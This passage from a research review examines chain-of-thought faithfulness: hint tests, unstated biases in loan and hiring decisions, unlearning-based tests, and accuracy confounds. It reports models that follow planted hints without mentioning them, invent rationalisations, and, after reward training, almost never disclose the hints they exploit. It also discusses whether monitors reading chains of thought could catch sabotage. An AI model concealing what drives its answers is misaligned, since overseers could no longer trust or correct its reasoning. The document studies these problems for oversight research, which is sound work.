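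Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for lack of space. Reinforcement learning on correct outcomes raised the acknowledgement rate only modestly before the rate levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

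How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model has nothing to comment on when a helpful hint agrees with its own reasoning, but has to resolve a conflict when the hint is harmful.

A chain of thought that acknowledges a hint may still be incomplete. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) therefore separate faithfulness from monitorability in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*. According to Young, they found that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits other key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

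### Twelve open models

Young's own study extends the test to 12 open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random and used it for all six kinds of hint. The models moved to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, not counting one kind of hint that only reordered the options. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 as an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's output) to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

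When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained only 7% of the variation between models. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are the same size, but the first acknowledged hints 81.0% of the time and the second 56.3%. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but with only 12 models that differ in so many ways, we can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

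DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young's hints were more explicit, and one told the model to use the information. The hosted model may also have changed between the studies, and the two judges may have applied different criteria. The results of cue tests depend partly on the hints, so comparing rates across studies is risky.

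### What counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) labelled the same 10,276 chains in three ways. A keyword detector looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted 74.4% of the chains as acknowledging the hint. A two-stage method accepted those chains and passed the rest to a panel of three LLM judges, which raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain on its own and gave the 69.7% above. It was supposed to accept a chain only if the hint served as a reason for the answer.

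| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Two-stage method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

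The two methods' labels differ most often for the professor hint. The two-stage method and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same label in 56.5% of those cases, and about 54% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each one finds an acknowledgement. In 883 cases only the two-stage method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

Young illustrates the disagreement with a chain of thought in which the model notes the professor's choice of B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword detector accepts this chain because it mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because the analysis is presented as independent. Young finds both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. For monitoring, the mention is enough, because it shows that something in the prompt might have swayed the model. The stricter reading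 is better for measuring faithfulness, since the model changed its answer after seeing the hint but wrote as if it would have reached B anyway.

The choice of method also changes the conclusions. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to an authority or to their own past answers, because the rates measured by Claude Sonnet 4 are lowest for those hints. But under the two-stage method, the models named the professor in 97% of cases, more often than any other source. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the two-stage method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third.

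None of the three methods was checked against human labels on these chains, so nobody knows which is most accurate. Young sensibly recommends reporting a range from at least two methods, but a range is only useful if each end has a clear meaning.

### Thinking text and visible answers

A user often sees only the reply a reasoning model writes after its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched the chain of thought and the reply separately for keywords related to the hint.

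| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and reply | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not in the reply ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never used a keyword in its replies, although 93% of its chains of thought contained one.

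Young describes this as suppression, but the most common pattern is simply a reply that consists of a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and chose C. Its reply was just "C", which left out the anatomy as well as the hint. Other replies are more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its reply then defended the hinted option D with a theory about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the chain.

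The keyword lists probably also exaggerate the gap. For the hint about an earlier answer, they include the word "consistent", which is common in reasoning of all kinds and is far more likely to appear in a chain of several thousand tokens than in a short reply. This hint has the highest share of chain-only matches, at 72.2%. Even so, anyone who wants to know what influenced a reasoning model should read its chain of thought as well as its reply.

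### Unfaithfulness without a planted hint

Real prompts seldom contain a sentence that names the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided planted hints by using reversed pairs of questions, like the one about the Ajay River and the salt flat. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
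- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In many flagged pairs, the model changed its facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film different release dates. When the researchers drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so some were probably flukes. A larger thinking budget didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with 64,000 tokens than with 1,024, because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had declined for lack of information with the smaller budget.

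The reversed questions reveal a lean towards Yes or No, but anything else in the prompt could also influence the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such influences. A language model reads a few sample inputs and proposes features that might matter, such as an applicant's religion or the tone of a letter. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each input that differ only in that feature. If the tested model's decisions shift by a statistically significant amount, an LLM judge checks whether the reasoning cited the feature as a justification in the cases where the decision flipped. The researchers report an unmentioned bias if the reasoning did so in no more than 30% of those cases.

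The tests covered seven models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The biases that the models' reasoning didn't mention changed acceptance rates by roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. QwQ-32B also preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not require it.

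The researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion in a loan application and left the finances alone. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

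Some decisions flip by chance, so the 12.4% is weaker evidence of omission than it looks. The reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more in favour of minority religions than against them. Religion must therefore account for at least a quarter of the flips, but it may not account for the rest. A model that cited religion every time it mattered might do so in only 26% of flips, and the 30% threshold would still flag it. Claude's 12.4% is well below 26%, so the omission is real. The threshold still needs the same correction for chance as a cue test.

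Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such features much more often. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it mentioned the feature only to call it irrelevant, and the judge tended to count this as a justification. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce unmentioned biases. On loans, QwQ-32B had as many as a comparable model without that training.

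### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues take such results as evidence that a chain of thought often rationalises an answer after the fact. They describe a trigonometry problem with an added hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic. An analysis of the model's internals showed that these steps had little effect on the answer.

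The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that researchers have read too much into omissions. It points out that people also leave out many of the factors behind their decisions, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless. In a cue test, though, researchers select cases where the hint appears to have decided the answer, so the omitted factor is not minor.

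Zaman and Srivastava make the most detailed case against cue tests. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets. The hints came from a professor, tags in the prompt, or black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the reasoning chains that followed a hint did not mention it. They then looked for signs that these chains were still faithful.

They began with other faithfulness tests. When they replaced the chains that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis, Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer in roughly 20 to 40% of cases with the professor hint. The other models did so in fewer than 20% of cases on most question sets. For the same Llama model, at least half the chains they could examine also passed a test of parametric faithfulness, which removes the content of a reasoning step from the model's weights. These tests measure whether the reasoning affects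 the answer. A chain can pass them without stating why it supports that answer, so the results do not contradict the cue test.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 chains, the probability was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. With the tags and black squares, extra chains made little difference. They argue that the probability should not rise as *k* grows if the model is unfaithful, and that an increase suggests the chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

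This inference doesn't work. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This rises with *k* whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. With *p* = 0.13 and *k* = 16 it is 0.89, so a model could nearly match Gemma's score while leaving the hint out of 87% of its chains. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but a user or monitor who reads a single chain will usually find no mention of the hint.

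Their third argument, from causal mediation analysis, is stronger. This method separates the effect that a hint has directly from the effect it has by changing the chain of thought. Say the hint points to D. The researchers combine the prompt with and without the hint, and the chain written with and without it, and measure the probability of D:

direct effect = *p*(D | hint, original chain) − *p*(D | no hint, original chain)

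indirect effect = *p*(D | no hint, hinted chain) − *p*(D | no hint, original chain)

If D has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.35 when only the prompt has the hint, and 0.40 when only the chain comes from the hinted run, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for every model and question set, even though none of these chains mentioned the hint. Generally, the direct effect was larger with the tags, which state the answer, and the indirect effect was larger with the black squares.

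So the silent chains do influence the answer. They could still be rationalisations, because a model that settles on D at the start and then writes an argument for it will also produce a chain that makes D more likely. Ruling this out requires showing that the model hadn't settled on an answer before it started writing.

### Nudges along the way

A hint can also affect the answer without appearing in the text by influencing the small choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which fact to bring up, how much weight to give it, and whether to recheck a step. The hint might make each choice slightly more likely to favour the hinted answer. The chain then leads to that answer, even if no single step looks odd. The loan decisions fit this description, since whether good credit outweighs a given debt is a matter of judgement.

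Macar and colleagues found direct support for this. They took reasoning chains that followed a hint without mentioning it, moved the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model tended to reach the hinted answer. The hint's influence had built up gradually in the text and persisted after the hint was removed.

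Bürger and colleagues provide the missing evidence against rationalisation. They gave open models of up to 31 billion parameters hard classification tasks. One task was to choose among 10 diagnoses for thyroid patients, using up to 22 facts about each patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the reasoning is very unlikely to be a justification added to an answer the model could already give.

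The researchers removed one fact at a time from the patient's record and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact. Repeating a fact from the record did not count as using it, because models often copy out the whole record before they begin reasoning.

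They also checked whether these facts affected the answer by changing the chain of thought. They took chains written without the fact, stopped each one where the model had settled on its answer, and put the fact back into the prompt without changing the chain. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from changes in the reasoning, as the nudging account predicts.

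This partly supports Zaman and Srivastava, because the chain of thought is faithful in the sense that it helps produce the answer, and calling it a rationalisation would be wrong. But it is also unfaithful, because it leaves out a cause that sometimes decided the answer. Someone checking for bias would read a sensible diagnosis and have no way of telling that the patient's sex had affected it.

How much this matters for oversight depends on what a monitor is looking for. In 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a chain of thought can be highly informative despite this kind of unfaithfulness, and Young agrees. The necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues supports this view, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, but would usually need to plan to sabotage a project unnoticed.

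Bürger and colleagues similarly suggest that an influence will show up in the text once the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it, provided training has not taught the model to conceal it. In earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025), where the task very likely required that many steps, monitors caught nearly everything. However, nobody has measured how many steps it takes, or whether the harmful behaviour developers worry about would need that many.

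## Does removing a step's content from inside the model change the answer?

Corruption tests and cue tests change only the text a model reads, not what it learned in training. Suppose a model is asked whether anyone could have recorded George Washington's speeches live to a compact disc. It writes that Washington lived from 1732 to 1799 and that the first compact discs came out in the 1980s, then answers no. If a researcher deletes the statement about compact discs and the answer stays the same, the statement may have had no effect. Or the model may have recalled the date from training, in which case the statement accurately described what it was using. A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the researcher changes the compact disc date to the 1780s and the model answers yes, it may just have followed a false statement in the prompt.

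Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, remove the step's content from the model's weights instead. (The Washington question is one of their examples.) If the answer then changes, they conclude that the model relied on that content. They call this parametric faithfulness, because "parameters" is another word for weights, and their method Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR).

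### How a model unlearns a step

The researchers have the model write a chain of thought, split it into sentences, and keep each sentence that has at least two content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or numbers). They then train the model to forget one sentence at a time, starting from the original model each time. The training makes each content word in the sentence less likely to follow the words before it. In the sentence about compact discs, these content words would include "discs" and "1980s". In early trials, unlearning the other words as well made the model less fluent.

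The training minimises the sum of two terms. One of them drives the forgetting:

forgetting term = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*₁/*p*₀)ᵝ)

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gives to a target word, *p*₁ is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β is a constant of 0.1. The term shrinks as *p*₁ falls, but it can't go below zero, and its effect on *p*₁ weakens as the word becomes less likely. A simpler method would minimize the logarithm of *p*₁ directly, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so the training often ruins the whole model.

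The other term limits changes to everything else by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. The researchers compute it on content words from four reasoning steps picked at random from other questions. They make five passes over the sentence and change only one matrix in each layer, the one that earlier work had identified as a place where models store facts. Unlearning doesn't replace the old fact with a new one, as a knowledge edit does.

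The researchers then ask the model the question again, this time without a chain of thought. A new chain could itself change the answer, and they couldn't tell this apart from the effect of the lost knowledge. They therefore use only questions on which the original model gave the same answer with and without a chain, and assume that it reasoned the same way both times.

That assumption is risky, especially on yes/no questions, where two different routes often lead to the same answer. The restriction also changes what the test measures, because the model could already answer these questions without writing anything. Early answering would therefore class many of the chains as post-hoc. Tutek and colleagues correctly reply that a post-hoc chain can still be a true account of reasoning that happened internally. But the test leaves out questions that the model gets right only by writing out its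 reasoning. According to the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, reading the chain should be most useful on those questions.

### Is the step gone, and is the rest intact?

A changed answer means little if the model still knows the step, or if training has damaged it generally. Tutek and colleagues check for both. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the original sentence, adjusted for its length:

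efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.24, efficacy is 40%. The researchers don't aim for 100%, because a model that could no longer produce an ordinary English sentence would probably be damaged in other ways.

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset whose answers stay the same after unlearning. The researchers also compared MMLU accuracy before and after unlearning the steps of ten chains per model and dataset. For each model and dataset, they chose the training strength with the highest efficacy among those that kept specificity at about 95% or more.

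With these settings, average specificity ranged from 94.8 to 99.5%, and MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. Efficacy varied much more, from 11% for Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) to 72% for Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA (science questions). Some of the steps described as "unlearned" were therefore only partly unlearned.

### Two scores

Let *a* be the model's original direct answer, *aᵢ* its answer after unlearning step *i*, and *T* the number of steps. The yes/no score from Tutek and colleagues is

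yes/no score = 1 if *aᵢ* ≠ *a* for at least one step, and 0 otherwise

Sun and colleagues, who also train models to do better on parametric faithfulness, add a score for the share of steps that matter:

share score = (number of steps for which *aᵢ* ≠ *a*) / *T*

For example, a four-step chain might originally give the answer B. Unlearning step 1, 2 or 4 leaves the answer at B, while unlearning step 3 changes it to C. The yes/no score is then 1, and the share score is 1/4 = 0.25.

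Tutek and colleagues defend the yes/no score by arguing that one such step is enough to show that the chain captures the gist of the model's reasoning. That is lenient, since the other three steps could be made up. The score also favours long chains, which have more chances to contain a step that changes the answer. The share score avoids this but penalises a chain for including harmless connecting sentences. Adding six such sentences to the four-step chain would lower its share score to 0.1, although the model would rely on step 3 exactly as before.

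### Results in small models

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets. The table gives the percentage of chains with a yes/no score of 1.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | OpenBookQA (science) | Sports | StrategyQA (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
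| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.6% | 44.3% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% | 68.6% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 22.2% | 29.1% |

The share of individual steps that changed the answer was much lower, between 8 and 32% on the four datasets for which the researchers report it. For Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, 71% of chains contained at least one such step, but only 27% of all steps changed the answer.

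In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning changed the answer more often than adding mistakes to the text did. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness. The two percentages aren't really comparable, though, because the model had no chain to read after unlearning. When the researchers inserted a mistake, it could still read the rest of the chain, which often included a sentence that stated the answer.

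The researchers also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, compare the chains the models wrote before and after unlearning. It judged that the new chain supported a different answer in 67 to 94% of cases. A high figure was expected, because the researchers had selected cases in which both the direct answer and the answer after a chain had changed. In these cases the text and the answer usually changed together, but this would also happen if unlearning had simply confused the model.

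### Unlearning something irrelevant

Tutek and colleagues regard the flip rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the answer can stay the same even when the chain is faithful, if the unlearning was too weak or the model had another way to reach the answer. But the flip rate is a lower bound only if every flip comes from the loss of the step's content. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by having models unlearn something other than the step's content.

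One control replaced the step with an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the same dataset, chosen to share as few content words with the step as possible. The other shuffled the step's words, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. Everything else followed the original procedure. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over the four datasets other than TruthfulQA.

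| Model | Actual step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model chose eyeglasses over mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets as the best example of an object that refracts light. Unlearning the step "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light" changed its answer, and so did unlearning the step "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally".

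Even the first of these flips is hard to interpret. The step names the answer, so training the model not to write "eyeglasses" could make it choose something else without removing any reason for the choice. The result with shuffled words also suggests this, although a model may recover some of a sentence's meaning even when its words are out of order.

The controls passed the usual checks. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence lowered the probability of the real step only 11% as much as unlearning the step itself, and specificity was mostly above 95%. So how can answers change this often in a model that looks undamaged? Part of the explanation is that the yes/no score gives each chain many chances to flip. A specificity of 95% means that one unrelated answer in 20 changes. If unlearning any sentence at all has a 5% chance of changing the answer, and the steps are independent, the chance of at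 least one flip is

1 − 0.95ᵀ

This chance is 19% for a chain of four steps and 30% for a chain of seven. LLaMA-3-8B wrote about four steps on average and Llama-3.2-3B about seven, so length probably accounts for some of the difference between their scores. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that flips became more common in longer chains, in both the controls and the original test. According to their description of the scoring, a flip after any of the five training passes counts, which raises the chance further.

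They propose subtracting the control rate from the original one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this leaves 14 percentage points with the irrelevant sentence and 12 with the shuffled words. More than 14% of the chains may be faithful, because subtraction also removes chains in which the model relies on a step but is so unsure of its answer that any disturbance would change it. If an irrelevant sentence does as much general damage as the real step, 14% is a minimum. The remaining difference is still evidence that some chains state knowledge the model uses.

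The effect almost disappears in the 70-billion-parameter model. On StrategyQA, unlearning the actual step changed 25.0% of answers, fewer than the 29.7% changed by either control. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suspect that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. But they reused the training strength chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, which may not suit a model nearly nine times its size. In either case, we can learn little about this model's reasoning from the test, and there is no reason to expect it to work better on the far larger systems of late 2026.

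These controls also undermine one of Tutek and colleagues' reasons for thinking the chains are generally faithful. Across all their settings, the more thoroughly a model forgot the steps (its efficacy), the more often its answer flipped, with a correlation of 0.889. But stronger training also does more general damage, so we'd expect this correlation whether the flips come from lost knowledge or from damage. On ARC-Challenge, the weaker of two settings for LLaMA-3-8B gave an efficacy of 35%, a specificity of 98% and flips in 47% of chains. The stronger setting gave an efficacy of 76% and flips in 70% of chains, but specificity fell to 81%.

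### Steps that people think matter

Tutek and colleagues rank the steps in a chain by their influence, which is the drop in the original answer's probability when the model unlearns a step. Influence can be negative, because unlearning some steps raises that probability.

The researchers compared this measure with human judgement on 100 steps written by the two Llama models. Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students who knew the field, saw the question, the model's answer and the whole chain, and rated from 1 to 5 how well a highlighted step supported the answer. Their ratings' correlation with influence was only 0.15.

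Tutek and colleagues treat this as further evidence that faithfulness and plausibility don't go together. The distinction is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Only one person rated each step, so we don't know how much raters would have agreed. And if many flips come from general damage to the model, influence is a noisy measure of what the model relied on, which would lower the correlation even if people were good judges.

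### Knowledge that survives and causes that go unstated

A model can hold the same fact in several forms. The efficacy check tests only the original wording after the original preceding text, so a model could pass it and still give the date of the first compact discs when asked another way. It could also reach the answer by a different argument, such as that nobody could record sound in the eighteenth century. In both cases the answer stays the same, so the step looks unfaithful.

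Weak unlearning has the same effect. Phi-3-mini had its two lowest flip rates on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, where its unlearning efficacy was also lowest, at 19% and 11%. The low flip rates there probably reflect incomplete unlearning. Tutek and colleagues chose factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than procedures such as arithmetic, so the current method is poorly suited to problems like the triangle problem.

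A different kind of error arises when the chain leaves something out. The researchers take the material to unlearn from the chain, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, the test neglects information that shapes the reasoning without appearing in it. In the thyroid experiments of Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex was such information. If every stated step in such a chain mattered to the answer, the chain would score perfectly on both measures, and the test would miss the omitted cause.

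The chains that Zaman and Srivastava tested this way left out the hint, which was a cause of the answer. Their pass rate of at least half for Llama-3.2-3B is also weak evidence without a control. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed the same model's answer 45.6% of the time, though they used different questions and prompts.

### Moving features from one run to another

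Researchers can also change a model's activations instead of its weights, which lets them target content that the written chain doesn't state. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from a run with chain-of-thought prompting and put them into a run without it. If the model then becomes more confident in the correct answer, the transplanted features must have carried something useful.

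They used Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two small open models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K word problems. To find the features they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Each problem appeared once after three worked examples with step-by-step solutions and once on its own. The researchers copied the values of selected features from the run with examples into the other run, converted the result back into activations, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They measured

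change = log *p*(correct answer after the transplant) − log *p*(correct answer before)

Copying features mostly raised the log-probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B. In one setting, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. In Pythia-70M the effects varied widely, with many large losses, and copying more features tended to make the results worse. Copying features in the opposite direction had little effect on Pythia-2.8B in most cases.

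As a control, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied randomly chosen features instead of those whose values differed most between the runs. In Pythia-2.8B, the random features often worked better. The researchers infer that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. Copying may instead have a fairly unspecific effect, such as preparing the model to answer a maths problem in the format of the examples. Copying features from a different problem would help to separate these explanations, because it would carry over the format but not the solution. The researchers also don't explain how they matched features between the runs. This matters because they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of run, so a given position in one list of features need not correspond to the same position in the other.

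The paper concludes that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. The experiment can't support this, because it doesn't involve a chain of thought that the model wrote. The researchers supplied the worked examples, and they took the transplanted activations from the second layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any reasoning about the problem. The results show that worked examples change the internal state of Pythia-2.8B in a way that favours correct answers, but they don't show whether steps written by the model would describe that state. A comparison of two small models also can't establish how the effect depends on size.

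## How do faithfulness scores depend on accuracy?

As the triangle problem showed, a model can reason unfaithfully and still be right, or reason faithfully and be wrong. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the chains while answering questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) counted the labels in the released data.

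| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Overall, 61% of the answers are right and 74% of the chains are faithful. The chain is unfaithful for 14% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Shen and colleagues originally reported different counts, which give 23% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones. These shares can't be worked out from the overall figures, which would allow anywhere from 0% of right answers to have unfaithful chains to 43%, if all 340 unfaithful chains had right answers.

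The labels themselves may depend on accuracy. The experts couldn't observe the models' computations, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts could probably see whether the answer was correct, and a wrong answer may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning.

A more accurate model does not necessarily have more faithful reasoning, either. On the algebra questions, Qwen was right 88.6% of the time and Llama 75.3%, but the experts called 26% of Qwen's chains unfaithful and 22% of Llama's. The four-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but there is no sign that Qwen's higher accuracy made its reasoning more faithful.

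### Questions a model can already answer

Accuracy also affects the tests directly, because a corruption test partly measures how hard the questions are for each model. For example, two models might both rely on their chain of thought whenever they need it, but one can answer 80 of 100 questions without it and the other only 40. If researchers destroy every chain, the first model will change at most 20 answers and the second up to 60. The test could therefore give the weaker model three times the score, although both models use their reasoning in the same way.

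Such a test measures whether the chain of thought is necessary. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats necessity as logically independent of sufficiency and completeness. Of these properties, necessity falls when a model becomes able to answer without the chain.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured the effect of question difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and let the model continue. The table gives each model's original accuracy, followed by how often the altered step led to a wrong answer. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

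| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma carried more errors through on the tasks where it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every task and carried through more errors on each. Differences in the kinds of alteration between GSM8K and the other tasks don't explain this pattern, because Gemma's rate also varied within MMLU, where the format and alterations stayed the same. It ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of questions about global facts.

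Accuracy doesn't fully explain how many errors a model carries through, though. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was close to Gemma's on BBH, but Llama carried through far fewer errors. GSM8K's word problems still contain the original numbers, so a model can recalculate a step that contradicts them. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, carried through few errors despite its low accuracy.

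Some errors on hard questions may also occur without the model following the altered step, because any disturbance could make it fail on a question it barely managed before. Jia and Mu found that words from the altered step reappeared more often in the continuations they labelled as carrying the error through, so at least some of the errors came from that step. Their automatic labels exaggerate the differences between tasks. In a random sample, two human annotators found that the error carried through in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the tasks did not change.

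Angdembay and colleagues found the same confound within a single set of questions. One score in the released data measures how much removing a reasoning step changes the probability of the answer. It averaged 0.405 for right answers with unfaithful reasoning and 0.230 for right answers with faithful reasoning, although a faithfulness test should score faithful reasoning higher. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again, while a model justifying an answer it could not reach by itself cannot.

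### Does reasoning become less faithful in larger models?

The confound with accuracy was visible in the first corruption tests, by Lanham and colleagues. Across their eight tasks, the early-answering score fell almost steadily as the model's accuracy without a chain of thought rose. The score was highest on algebra problems, where this accuracy was 28%, and lowest on the easier science questions, where it was 96%.

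Some of this follows from arithmetic. On the easier science questions the model was also 96% accurate with a chain. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 92% of them, so writing a chain could change at most 8% of its answers. In general,

share of answers that change ≤ error rate without a chain + error rate with a chain

A chain can change many answers with little effect on accuracy, because the corrections and new mistakes can nearly cancel out. On LogiQA's logic questions, the chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but the early-answering score of 0.26, the second highest of any task, shows that it changed many answers.

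Lanham and colleagues measured how often a chain of thought changed the answers of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. It changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other model's on six. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the problems got easier. The researchers concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

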